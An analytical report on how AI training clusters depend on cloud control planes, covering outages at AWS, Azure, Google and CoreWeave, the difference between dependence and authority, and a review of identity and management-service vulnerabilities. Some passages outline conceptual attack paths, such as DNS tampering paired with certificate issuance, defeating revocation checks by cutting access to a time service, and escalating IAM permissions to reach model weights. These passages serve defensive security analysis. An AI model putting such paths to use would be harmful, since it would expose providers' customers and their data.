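| Staff sign in | IAM Identity Center | Home region and any copies, but the default sign-in address is in Northern Virginia | New sign-ins | Whether staff can sign in if the link to the parent region fails |
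| Servers start | EC2, and EKS for containers | Regional, but creating an EKS cluster also needs Northern Virginia | New servers and clusters | Whether the site can launch servers by itself |
| The job gets credentials | Security Token Service (STS) | Regional, but permission changes come from Northern Virginia | Renewals, then access to storage when the old credentials expire | Whether the site can issue credentials by itself |
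| The job gets encryption keys | Key Management Service | Regional | Opening encrypted data if the server does not already hold the key | Whether the key service runs on site |
| The job saves weights | S3, or storage in the same zone | Regional or zonal, but creating a bucket needs Northern Virginia | Saving and loading checkpoints | – (AWS offers storage on site) |
| Logs leave the cluster | CloudWatch | Regional | Remote monitoring | How long the site can keep unsent logs |
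| A new server replaces a failed one | EC2, sometimes through SageMaker HyperPod | Regional | The whole job, if it has no spare server | How many spares are on site |

Most everyday steps are regional. The entries for Northern Virginia come mainly from the list of global services that AWS has published since 2022, and most involve setting up or changing something. A developer who creates the clusters, buckets and permissions in advance can avoid most of these steps while the job runs.

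Credentials are the most likely way for a failure elsewhere in the cloud to affect a job that needs no changes. A job often uses temporary credentials to read its training data and save its checkpoints. If the credential service fails, the job can keep working normally until its credentials expire, then lose access to storage. The developer might not connect the lost access to the earlier failure, because the chips and the storage would both be working.

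Encryption keys can add a dependency on the customer's own systems. AWS lets AI Factory customers hold their keys outside AWS, in an External Key Store. The job then needs both the customer's key system and AWS's to be working. A customer may accept that risk in return for more control over the keys.

Losing the logs would do the least immediate harm. In September 2026, performance measurements for CoreWeave's eastern US sites were slow or intermittent for more than 21 hours, but CoreWeave reported no effect on customers' jobs, according to Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026). Staff could still miss another fault while the measurements are unreliable.

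The gaps in the last column matter because an AI Factory could be cut off from its parent region. AWS has documented this situation more fully for its older Outposts racks. If an Outposts rack loses its connection, its servers and disks keep working and staff can reach them over the local network, according to AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance*. But requests to launch, start or stop servers might fail. The rack keeps logs and measurements for up to seven days, and may lose some if it stays disconnected longer.

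When a Kubernetes cluster on Outposts is disconnected from its AWS region, staff cannot use IAM to sign in to it, according to AWS, although they can connect to it over the local network. Programs that get their credentials from STS cannot renew them, because STS runs in the region. AWS therefore advises against using regional services in programs that must keep working during a disconnection.

An AI Factory may behave like an Outposts rack, because both have a parent region. But it is much larger, so AWS may have given it more local management. The FAQ says that training and its data stay on site unless the customer chooses to use regional services such as S3, but it doesn't say whether training could continue without the region.

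### One broken server can stop all the others

Static stability protects a training job less well than a website. A website with enough spare servers can lose some and still handle all its visitors. In a large training job, the chips work in step, so one slow or broken part can hold up the rest, as Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says in Microsoft's Fairwater article. A control plane failure should affect only changes to the system, but the job may stop if a server breaks during the failure and can't be replaced.

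Suppose a job needs 1,000 servers and one breaks every three hours. In October 2025, launching servers in Northern Virginia was difficult for about 14 hours, during which the job would have lost four or five. With five spares already running, it could have continued, with short pauses to reload the last checkpoint. Without spares, it would have stopped at the first breakdown, leaving 999 healthy servers idle.

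By default, Google holds back some of a customer's reserved chips as spares and replaces faulty machines automatically. Customers can instead choose "All Capacity" mode, which lets them use every chip but makes them handle failures themselves. They might run less important work on the extra chips and interrupt it when the main job needs a replacement. Either way, moving the job to a spare machine probably still requires some working management software.

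On AWS, SageMaker HyperPod, a managed service for AI clusters, can reboot or replace faulty servers automatically. AWS's *Automatic node recovery* recommends this setting. The alternative only labels faulty servers and leaves the repair to the customer. Automatic replacement is normally much faster, but if HyperPod removed a server while EC2's control plane was failing, the cluster could be left without a replacement. Redshift's automation caused a similar problem in October 2025.

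Recovery on a customer's own site also depends on having spare hardware there. If a server in an Outposts rack fails and the rack has no free capacity, the programs on that server stay stopped until the customer frees capacity or AWS brings new hardware. AWS can schedule a visit as soon as two business days after speaking with the customer. An AI Factory with few spares could have the same problem even if every control plane worked.

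### What outages did to AI workloads

The October 2025 outage in Northern Virginia made it hard to start or enlarge clusters. AWS reports failed launches and scaling delays in its container services, including EKS, for more than 14 hours. STS also had errors and delays in the region during two 88-minute periods. The DynamoDB failure caused the first, and the load balancers' faulty health checks caused the second, which came the next morning. A training job with healthy servers and valid credentials could have kept running throughout, but one that was due to start that night, or that needed new credentials during the STS errors, might have failed.

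AWS's post-incident report does not mention any training cluster or Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. They may still have been affected, because AWS refers readers elsewhere for the full list of services. The report therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI work stopped.

According to CoreWeave's *Status page and during-incident playbook*, programs usually keep running when the Kubernetes control plane is unavailable, and training jobs that don't call it are typically unaffected. Storage problems are more serious because they can interrupt saving and loading checkpoints. On 13 August 2026, a network fault in one European zone interfered with requests to the control plane, but CoreWeave saw no effect on running programs, according to the notice in IsDown's *Network Connectivity Issue* (2026).

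Pingoru recorded 11 CoreWeave incidents that began in September and October 2026. CoreWeave labelled four of them global:

| Date | What failed worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Credentials for stored data | 55 min |
| 15 September | Creating or editing dedicated model services | 3 h 10 min |
| 6 October | The management website | 42 min |
| 13 October | Downloading the files that connect staff to their clusters | 1 h 6 min |

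The global incidents lasted 5 hours and 53 minutes in total. Three of them mainly affected people who were trying to manage or change something, and CoreWeave said that model services already running on 15 September continued normally. The credentials failure was more dangerous for running jobs, because a job that needed new credentials could have been unable to read its data or save a checkpoint.

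The other seven incidents were limited to particular sites or areas, and some did much more damage. On 22 October, one site lost both of its power feeds, which interrupted jobs and shut down some racks. CoreWeave restored most of the capacity within a day, but the power and cooling failed again on 25 October, and the incident stayed open until 3 November. For running jobs, the worst failure of those two months was an ordinary local one. These figures come from CoreWeave's own notices and do not show how many customers each incident affected.

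CoreWeave also had global sign-in problems earlier in the year. On 17 June, customers had trouble loading or signing in to the management website during an incident that lasted 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to Pingoru's *CoreWeave incident* (2026). A 22-minute fault on 9 April also affected another cloud provider's customers. Some programs on CoreWeave use a CoreWeave web address to prove their identity to outside services, such as AWS's STS. That address returned errors for some clusters, according to IsDown's *CKS OIDC Discovery Endpoint Degraded* (2026). A developer who trains on CoreWeave and keeps data on AWS could therefore lose access to the data even while AWS is working normally.

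Services that answer users' questions look up more information than a training job does. The failure of Azure OpenAI in Sweden Central on 29 September 2026 began in a system that retrieves information about the customer's account for each request. A surge in lookups used up the available network connections, so servers failed a health check that required them to reach the database. Microsoft confirmed after nearly four hours that the database was healthy. Adding capacity didn't end the failure. At 15:40 UTC, engineers changed the health check to no longer require a remote connection, and the service recovered 18 minutes later.

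This failure had a regional cause, so it is not evidence that Azure OpenAI depends on a global control plane. It does show that a smaller supporting system can cause errors for customers even when the chips are ready to run a model, as Gemini's safety filter did in February. Customers who let Microsoft send their requests to several regions may have had fewer errors, but Microsoft's review does not report whether they did.

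OpenAI has also described an earlier outage, lasting several hours, that began in systems it ran itself. It had installed a new monitoring service on its Kubernetes clusters. According to OpenAI's report, quoted on the blog ahmet.im, the service made every server in each cluster send demanding requests to the control plane. Each request took more work in a larger cluster, which also had more servers sending requests, so doubling the number of servers could have roughly quadrupled the load. The control planes failed, and OpenAI's services went down. A developer that reserves every server in a building can therefore still bring down the whole cluster with one change of its own.

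During a separate sign-in failure, OpenAI extended the life of its access tokens so that fewer users would need new ones while the system that issued them was having problems. It also switched to a second region and planned to stop temporary faults from logging out users whose tokens were still valid. Extending the life of temporary credentials could help a training job in the same way, but a stolen credential would also work for longer.

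No public evidence shows what the October 2025 outages did to a frontier training cluster. Anthropic was using Project Rainier by the end of that month, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October. Outsiders can't tell whether the launch failures in Northern Virginia could have reached Rainier's Indiana campus, because Amazon has not named the region that manages it. The Front Door failure on 29 October affected parts of Entra ID, but Microsoft has not disclosed how staff sign in to the Fairwater sites. To settle the question, a developer would have to publish how many of its chips were idle during the outages, and why.

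## Does a dependency that shows in an outage also give an attacker a path?

Sometimes it does, but an outage alone doesn't show this, because a system can depend on something that has no control over it. A power cut stops every server in a building, but the electricity company can't read the files on them. Similarly, if a failure in Northern Virginia stops work in Ireland, it doesn't follow that someone who broke into the same system in Northern Virginia could reach data in Ireland.

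Some dependencies give an attacker a path even though they don't show in an outage. Overlooking one of these is more dangerous than wrongly treating a dependency that does show as a path for attack. If the company that supplies the servers' operating system closed tonight, the servers would still be running tomorrow, but a malicious update from that company could copy every file.

### Two kinds of arrow

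In a diagram of a cloud, grey arrows can show availability dependence and red arrows can show authority. A grey arrow runs from a cluster to each system that must be up for the cluster to run, start, change or recover. A red arrow runs from a system to anything it can change, read or grant access to.

An outage shows which systems depend on the one that failed (the grey arrows). An attacker who takes over a system can use it to gain access to others (the red arrows), often in several steps. For example, an attacker might go from an administrator's account to the permission rules, then to a storage bucket, and then to the model weights.

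| Availability dependence | Authority over data | Example | If it fails | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Azure Front Door | Visitors can't reach the website | The attacker could read or alter visitors' traffic |
| Yes | No | A quota check that only counts usage | Requests stop | The attacker could block requests or allow too many |
| No | Yes | A system that installs software updates | Running servers carry on | The attacker could change what the servers do |
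| No | No | A provider's public status page | Customers lose information | The attacker could mislead customers |

The same system can belong in different rows for different tasks. For example, a server may keep running without the sign-in service, but an administrator cannot change the server without it.

Front Door would belong in the first row even if it had never failed, because of what its edge servers need for their normal work. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the settings each server loads refer to customers' certificates and to the secrets used to sign web addresses. The servers need these to decrypt visitors' requests and apply customers' rules.

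An outage reveals little about whether a dependency belongs in the first or second row. The code that crashed in Google's Service Control in June 2025 checked quotas, and code that only checks quotas can't give anyone access to a file. But Service Control also checks whether each request has permission, so the program as a whole helps determine who can reach customers' data. Customers would have received errors even if Service Control had checked only quotas.

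A spare system makes an outage less likely but gives an attacker another way in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff have two independent ways to sign in, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. Both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time. If an attacker also has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each one, the chance of getting in through at least one is 1.99%, almost twice as high as with a single route.

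### Authority that no outage reveals

AWS's support systems can act in customers' accounts through a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS itself decides what this role may do. According to the documentation for its China partition, AWS added 217 permissions to the role in one update for troubleshooting. The number is a poor measure of the role's power, because one permission to read stored files could matter more than 200 to list settings.

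On 21 December 2021, AWS mistakenly gave the support role permission to read files in S3. It withdrew the permission after 8 hours and 35 minutes (AWS, 2021). Nothing stopped working, so a customer looking for outages would have found no sign of the change.

AWS says nobody used the permission and nobody could have. Only a tightly controlled set of support systems can take on the role, and those systems have no function for reading S3 files. The mistake granted only the permission, and reaching the data also required access to the role and a system that could use the permission. Customers had to trust AWS about those last two, although customers who logged every file read could check whether anyone had read their files.

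Software updates give a provider another, less obvious kind of authority. The update behind the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 had been on the gateway servers since the summer. The outage was an accident, but Microsoft had changed how those servers behaved months before anyone outside the company had a reason to notice.

### What certificates do when DNS is wrong

A dependency on DNS can both cause an outage and give an attacker a path, although encryption limits what the attacker can do with it. When a server in Ireland uploads model weights to a storage service, it looks up the service's name, receives a numerical address and connects. In October 2025 the DNS answer for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia was empty, so programs had no address to connect to. A false answer could have sent them to an attacker's machine instead.

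An encrypted connection guards against this. Before the server sends any data, the machine at the other end must present a certificate from a trusted organisation confirming that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the service's name. It must also prove that it holds the matching secret key. An impostor normally can't do this, so the server ends the connection, and the attacker has caused an outage without obtaining the weights.

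This protection is weaker against someone who can edit the official DNS records. Organisations that issue certificates often ask applicants to prove they control a name by publishing a particular DNS record. An attacker who can write records for the name can pass this check and get a valid certificate for a new key.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned federal agencies in an emergency directive about attackers who tamper with DNS to redirect traffic. An attacker who also has a valid certificate can decrypt the redirected traffic, inspect or alter it, and pass it on to the real service without users seeing a warning. The danger continues after the redirection ends if, for example, the attacker has collected passwords.

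SecureWorld reports that CISA's recommended defences include checking DNS records, securing the accounts that can change them, and watching certificate transparency logs. These logs are public records of newly issued certificates, so a domain owner can use them to spot a certificate it never requested, but only after the attacker has it. Encrypting the weights before the upload gives stronger protection, because an impostor without the key would receive only unreadable data.

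The AWS Enactors involved in the DynamoDB failure could change the DNS records that directed customers to the database, so an attacker who controlled them could presumably have redirected traffic. The attacker would still have needed a valid certificate. AWS has not published whether the Enactors could write the kind of record used to obtain one, or what other controls protect certificates for its own names.

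### Model weights in an Irish bucket

Suppose an AI developer keeps its model weights in an S3 bucket in Ireland, thousands of kilometres from Northern Virginia, and encrypts them with a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). A server in Ireland loads the weights as follows.

1. The server presents temporary credentials for a role.
2. AWS checks the role's permissions in Ireland, along with any limits the developer has set for all its accounts and the bucket's own policy.
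3. KMS in Ireland checks that the role may use the key, then helps S3 decrypt the file.
4. S3 sends the weights to the server.

Every step happens in Ireland, but some of the rules come from elsewhere.

| Rule | Where AWS checks it | Where a change is made | What a malicious change could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role's permissions, and who may take on the role | Ireland | Northern Virginia | Give someone new access |
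| Limits on all the developer's accounts | Ireland | Northern Virginia | Remove a barrier |
| The bucket's policy | Ireland | Ireland, but the change needs Northern Virginia | Give someone new access |
| The key's policy | Ireland | Ireland | Let someone new decrypt the weights |

According to AWS's published list of dependencies, changing the bucket's policy depends on Northern Virginia (a grey arrow). The list doesn't establish whether a system there could rewrite the policy on its own (a red arrow).

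The key looks like an independent regional barrier, because AWS does not list KMS among the services with a global control plane, but its independence depends on its policy. The default policy lets IAM rules grant use of the key, so someone who can write those rules centrally could grant access to both the file and the key. The developer can instead name the permitted roles in the key's policy. An attacker then couldn't use the key by creating a new role, but IAM also controls who can take on the permitted roles.

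The power of a stolen administrator account to grant access is well documented, because such accounts exist for that purpose. It is less certain whether an intruder inside AWS's own control plane could do the same. AWS describes how IAM copies changes to other regions without mentioning any independent approval in those regions, but it may have internal safeguards that it doesn't publish.

If the server was loading these weights during the October 2025 outage, it should have succeeded throughout, because AWS says that reading an existing bucket does not depend on a control plane. A developer who watched only the server would have concluded that the weights did not depend on Northern Virginia. An administrator who tried to change the role's permissions might have failed, because PPC Land reported that AWS's notices listed IAM updates among the affected features. That failure would have revealed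 a dependency on Northern Virginia, but neither the server's reads nor the attempted change would have shown who could open the bucket.

The Redshift failure was a better clue that Northern Virginia had authority over users' access, because Redshift looked up users' group memberships there. Groups commonly determine what a user may do, so a false response might have given someone the wrong rights. The failure alone doesn't show this, since Redshift could have failed in the same way if it had relied on Northern Virginia only for the correct time.

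### Why good static stability hides authority

The better a region can keep running on its last known settings, a property called static stability, the less an outage reveals about who controls it. When Northern Virginia is unreachable, the Ireland region keeps applying the last permissions it received, then applies the next change when the connection returns. For a few hours, Northern Virginia can't change permissions in Ireland, but customers see only that their servers kept running.

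The December 2023 delay in permission changes was more informative because customers noticed that the changes were missing. A customer can test for central authority in a similar way, by making a change instead of cutting a connection. The developer could remove a test user's right to read a harmless file and see when that user's requests start to be refused in the Ireland region. This would show what the developer's own administrators can do through the central control plane, but not what AWS's staff and internal systems can do.

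Checking a rule locally is also different from deciding it locally. In a book on secure and reliable systems, Google's engineers describe an example of local decisions. Each Google location has its own system for approving the programs that run there, and machines accept programs only from their local system. This is meant to stop an attacker in one location from spreading to others. The engineers note that a single approval system for all of Google would be "quite valuable to an attacker".

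Even this arrangement has a shared part, the list of trusted locations that Google distributes to all its machines. Google can cut off a compromised location by sending out a new list. Whoever controls the list therefore has some authority everywhere, though it is narrower than the authority to approve every program.

Removing a dependence can also give authority to a different system. During an outage, a customer may be unable to edit its account-wide rules to let staff use administrator permissions. AWS suggests writing a permanent rule in advance that grants these permissions to anyone whose sign-in carries a certain label. The customer's identity provider adds the label when someone needs it. The customer then no longer depends on Northern Virginia to grant the permissions, but anyone who takes over the identity provider can grant them too, without changing any rules in AWS.

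### How an outage weakens security directly

An outage can also help an attacker who has already got in another way. Suppose the developer discovers during a failure in Northern Virginia that someone has stolen an employee's long-term access key. Deleting the key requires IAM's control plane, so the thief could keep using the key in Ireland until the control plane can be reached again.

The developer could probably take the cruder step of disabling the encryption key in Ireland. KMS runs separately in each region, so an administrator who can still sign in should be able to do this. It would stop both the intruder and the developer's own servers from loading the weights, but it wouldn't affect any copy the intruder had already made.

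Microsoft's customers face a similar problem with Entra ID. Since 2021 Microsoft has run a backup sign-in system on separate infrastructure, which stores sessions for up to three days. It also handles a small share of sign-ins on normal days, so that Microsoft knows it works. But administrators can't create accounts or change group membership during an outage, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The Stack reported that the Azure services affected on 29 October 2025 included the portal and identity management. The failure therefore reached some of the tools administrators would use to remove an intruder.

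An outage may also delay logs. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists Google's logging service among the products affected in June 2025. IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI*, a copy of AWS notices about a failure in Northern Virginia, lists CloudWatch, which collects logs and measurements, and AWS Config, which records changes to settings. Neither source shows that any security records were lost. Late logs can still help an investigation, but they are little use for stopping an intruder who is already copying files.

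A customer who has not been logging access to an S3 bucket may also be unable to start, because turning on a bucket's access logs is one of the S3 operations that depend on Northern Virginia.

When normal sign-in fails, staff turn to emergency accounts. These need broad permissions and must work without the usual systems, which also makes them useful to an attacker. Google's engineers warn against accounts that are exempt from the normal controls for revoking access, because a successful attack on one could defeat all of those controls. Locking the credentials in a vault, as AWS advises, reduces the risk, but someone has to take them out during an outage, when staff are in a hurry and monitoring may be unreliable.

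The alternatives also have weaknesses. AWS describes an emergency access method that avoids separate IAM users, but it relies on the customer's external identity provider. AWS also warns that some physical security keys may not work as a second sign-in step when a region can't reach the central IAM service, so a customer might be tempted to keep an emergency account that needs only a password.

Engineers sometimes switch off checks to restore service. Google ended its June 2025 outage by disabling the part of Service Control that handled the new quota policies. It then froze manual policy changes until it could repair the system, which limited the chance of another mistake. AWS stopped its system from removing load balancers that appeared unhealthy. These checks protected capacity and reliability, and neither company reported disabling a check on who could read customers' files. But engineers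 under pressure may disable a check without knowing everything it protects, particularly when one program handles both quotas and permissions.

### Does failing closed protect the data?

Providers can reply that a well-designed permission check fails closed, meaning it refuses a request when it can't get an answer. An outage then makes data unavailable instead of exposing it. Google's engineers give the example of a missing list of permissions, which a system built for reliability would treat as "allow all" and one built for security would treat as "deny all".

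The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 partly supports this reply. Users stayed signed in, but Google's systems could not determine what they were allowed to do. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that Spotify consistently returned an error meaning "unauthorised". ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank policy fields as a refusal. Other copies crashed, and their requests also failed.

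However, this kind of monitoring is poorly suited to detecting the opposite failure, in which a broken check lets requests through. ThousandEyes sends requests that ought to succeed and records those that don't, so a broken check that let them through would have looked like normal service. Some regions did return normal responses, and ThousandEyes suggests that a few may have been bypassing the failed quota checks. Testing whether permission checks failed closed would have required sending requests that ought to be refused.

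AWS's Support Center behaved less predictably, because the outcome depended on how its account check broke. If the check had not responded, the Support Center would have failed open, letting people past the check. Instead, the check returned wrong results, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. Other sign-in controls presumably still applied, but AWS doesn't describe them.

During an outage, Entra ID's backup system extends existing sessions but refuses new sessions and guests. Microsoft says that renewing existing sessions accounts for more than 90% of sign-in requests, so refusing all of them would lock out most users. If the system can't check something live, such as the user's role, the user's group or signs that someone has stolen the account, it relies by default on information from the start of the session.

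Suppose a company requires a second sign-in step for administrators. An employee signs in at 9 a.m. with only a password and becomes an administrator at noon. If Entra ID fails at 1 p.m., the backup system may still treat the employee as an ordinary user and not ask for the second step. It also extends sessions that would normally require a new sign-in every hour.

Microsoft sees no direct security concern in this default, but acknowledges in its documentation that a user's role or group may have changed since the session began. The backup system does receive the same instant revocation notices as the main one, so a user whose session has been revoked can't get back in.

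Customers can choose to fail closed instead, one policy at a time, but this can block more people than intended. If a policy applies only to administrators, the backup system can't confirm during an outage who is an administrator, so it refuses everyone who tries to use the protected application. Microsoft recommends applying such policies to named individuals. Customers also can't test this beforehand, because Microsoft offers no way to simulate the backup system.

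When a check fails open, an attacker can exploit its dependence on another service by making that service unreachable. Google's book gives the example of a database that records which credentials are no longer valid. The database relies on a time service and accepts every properly signed credential if it can't reach that service. An attacker who floods the network connection to the time service can make cancelled credentials work again without controlling either system.

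Google's engineers recommend giving each server a local list of revoked credentials. This makes revocation statically stable, meaning that if the central service stops, the servers continue to reject every credential already on the list, though they can't receive new revocations.

Failing closed offers no protection when the system that grants permission is working but an attacker controls it. If a malicious rule opened the Irish bucket, there would be no failure for the check to respond to. The providers' reply is a reasonable defence against accidental exposure during an outage, but it doesn't address who controls the authority to grant access.

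Strict checks for cancelled credentials can let an intruder cause an outage by cancelling every valid credential at once. Google's engineers describe a partial defence in which each server rejects any list that would cancel its own credentials. If the intruder tries to cancel them all, every server ignores the list. The most damaging list is then one that cancels the credentials of half the servers. The other half will accept it, but at least half of the servers keep working.

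## Have attackers reached shared control planes?

Yes. In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. In November 2026 Microsoft closed a flaw that had let outsiders use management functions in some customers' Azure services and read the keys and passwords stored there. Researchers have found other flaws that could have reached much further, but providers fixed them before any known abuse. No public report of these cases says that anyone took model weights.

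Such cases are better evidence of authority than outages are, because they show what someone in control of a system could read or change. But the public accounts are much less detailed. A provider usually publishes a timeline to the minute after a large outage, while it may publish a few lines and a severity score after a security flaw.

### The signing key of 2023

When someone signs in to Microsoft's cloud, the identity system issues a token, which is data that identifies the user to other services. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and its services trust tokens with a valid signature. Anyone who steals such a key can pose as other people. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China had one of these keys.

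The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents for the government, reported in April 2024 that the intruders had read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people around the world. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The earliest access the Board reported was in mid-May 2023. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and alerted Microsoft. It could detect the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had and had written its own alert for unusual access to mail. Other victims had little chance of noticing, and only Microsoft could invalidate the key. Microsoft later included more of these logs in its cheaper plans.

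The intruders may have had the key for much longer than a month. Microsoft created it in 2016 and could not tell the Board how or when they had obtained it. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com, but a fault in Microsoft's checks let it work for business accounts too.

The key was still valid partly because of an earlier outage. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand. According to the Board, it stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage, and it had no automated process ready to take over. Stopping made another outage less likely, but it also meant that anyone who had copied the old key could still use it.

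The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked.

Only the theft of email is established. The security company Wiz argued in 2023 that the key could also have given the attackers access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in. Microsoft called such claims speculative.

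### A flaw that could have opened almost every tenant

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The flaw bypassed the boundaries between tenants, Microsoft's term for each organisation's own set of users and settings. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability re-scored to perfect 10 critical* reports that an attacker could have compromised virtually every tenant in the world.

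In an account published that September, Mollema wrote that he could have acted as any user in any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators. Those administrators can give themselves rights over the tenant's Azure resources, so the flaw could also have exposed stored files. He thought he probably could not have accessed Microsoft's separate national clouds.

Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report, and customers had nothing to install or change. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own records. Customers could not easily check this themselves because, according to Mollema, an intruder could have read much of a tenant's directory without leaving an entry in that tenant's logs.

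BeyondMachines' headline refers to the flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm could follow, but not whether anyone has used it. CVSS separately rates the possible harm to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (stopping a service).

Another Entra ID flaw scored 10.0 in August 2026. It could have let an outsider run code in the service, and Microsoft (2026) rated all three kinds of harm as high. A Microsoft engineer found the flaw. Microsoft first reported on 20 August that attackers had exploited it. The company changed this to "No" a day later, after a journalist asked about it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw* (2026). The page's summary, which search engines display, still describes the flaw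 as exploited, so a count of break-ins based on early headlines would wrongly include this one.

Microsoft did not say how long the August flaw had existed or how many tenants it could have affected. It told customers they did not need to do anything.

### Front Door, the management layer and the AI services

Some of the systems involved in the October 2025 outages have also had serious security flaws. CIRCL's *Azure Front Door Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw that Microsoft disclosed in January 2026, less than three months after Front Door's worldwide failure. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could have given an outsider greater powers over the service. The US cybersecurity agency CISA described its possible technical impact as total and recorded no exploitation. On 5 February, Microsoft fixed a second Front Door flaw with the same score, according to BeyondMachines'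 *Microsoft Patches Critical Elevation of Privilege Flaws in Azure Services*.

Both security flaws were failures of access control, whereas the October defects crashed servers. Engineers could have fixed everything the outages revealed and still left both security flaws in place. The outages did show that a very large number of customers depended on Front Door, so its flaws could affect all of them.

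In the same week of January, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Azure Resource Manager, which receives management requests for the whole Azure cloud. This is probably the closest Azure case to a flaw in the global control plane itself. An attacker would have needed some valid access, but could then have gained more. CIRCL's *Azure Resource Manager Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.9 and, again, lists no known exploitation. Neither the score nor the short description shows whether an attacker could have crossed from one customer's resources to another's.

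The flaws closest to AI work were in Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building, running and managing AI applications and agents. On 17 September 2026, Microsoft disclosed that a critical Foundry function did not verify users' identities, which could have let an outsider gain higher privileges. The flaw scored 10.0 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. Researcher Rémy Marot had reported the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone else had exploited it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026).

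This was at least the third such flaw in Foundry that year. Lutra Security's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) lists one from April that also scored 10.0. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes another, from May, that affected agents customers had published to Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* records a flaw of the same general type in Azure OpenAI.

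In this list, "elevation of privilege" means only that an attacker could have gained rights they should not have had. Those rights might have covered one customer's chatbot or every model on the platform. Microsoft described the September flaw only briefly and did not say which. Customers did not have to fix anything, but they also could not tell what they had risked.

### Two flaws that attackers used first

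Attackers had exploited two other flaws by the time Microsoft fixed them on 19 November 2026, gaining management powers through one and only information through the other.

The more serious flaw was in Azure API Management, a service that checks and forwards requests to a company's APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate with one another. To do this, it often stores the passwords and keys of the systems behind it. CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, reports in *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management* that an outsider could carry out administrative operations on an affected customer's service, including managing those secrets.

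The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026) quotes a private notice in which Microsoft told customers that it had identified the flaw on 18 November and fixed it the next day. According to the notice, only older "classic" versions of the service were at risk, and only if the customer had not followed Microsoft's security advice. The notice did not include the date the attacks began, so nobody outside Microsoft can calculate how long they went unnoticed.

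Norway's National Security Authority publicly named the flaw. It said an unknown attacker had been looking for access tokens and other secrets, and the flaw had affected several Norwegian businesses. The energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi were among them. The authority had seen no evidence of consequences for Norwegian businesses, but it warned that the flaw also affected organisations in other countries. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were exposed.

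The reports became more definite over the next two weeks. Microsoft wrote in its notice that an outsider "could have used" the flaw to reach secrets. On 24 November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* that attackers had stolen credentials. By early December, Microsoft had confirmed in its public record of the flaw that attackers had exploited it, and CISA had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

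Customers had more to do here than in the other Azure cases. An outage normally ends when the provider repairs the fault, but KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List* (2026) stresses that Microsoft's repair did not cancel any stolen credentials. Each exposed customer had to replace its stored secrets, then look for strange activity in every system those secrets could open.

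This also makes it hard to say how far the flaw reached. The attacker's control over API Management ended on 19 November, but the security researcher Anders Kristiansen wrote that their access to other systems depends on what each stolen credential allows and whether it is still valid. A key stored in API Management might open only a test database, or everything the customer owns.

Some customers found it hard to learn whether the flaw had affected them. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their data has leaked. He thought the flaw had probably not affected his service, but called Microsoft's notice "infuriatingly vague", according to iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?*. On 24 November, five days after closing the flaw, Microsoft sent customers a notification that gave the criteria for exposure.

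The second flaw was in Entra Connect Health, which monitors the identity systems that customers run on their own premises. Attackers used the flaw to read administrators' email addresses and tenants' names, identifiers and countries. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data*, reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July and discovered it 109 days later, on 9 November. The repair came 10 days after that. The attackers may have found the flaw at any point in that period.

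They could read this information but not change it, so they obtained data from a shared management service without gaining control of it. An attacker could still use the list of administrators to trick one of them into giving up a password. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, names such phishing as the main risk. Affected customers could not undo the leak, but they could warn their administrators.

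### Cloud One

On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. The story, which also ran in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), relies on five anonymous sources. The Air Force declined to comment on the security of specific systems.

Three of the five described the breach. Two said staff had discovered it within the past month or so, during a system upgrade. Only one said the intruders had reached the control plane. That person compared it to a universal remote that intruders could in theory use to check the status of military aircraft or follow the movement of spare parts. It was unclear whether they had done so. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they stole any data, and it did not report when they first got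 in.

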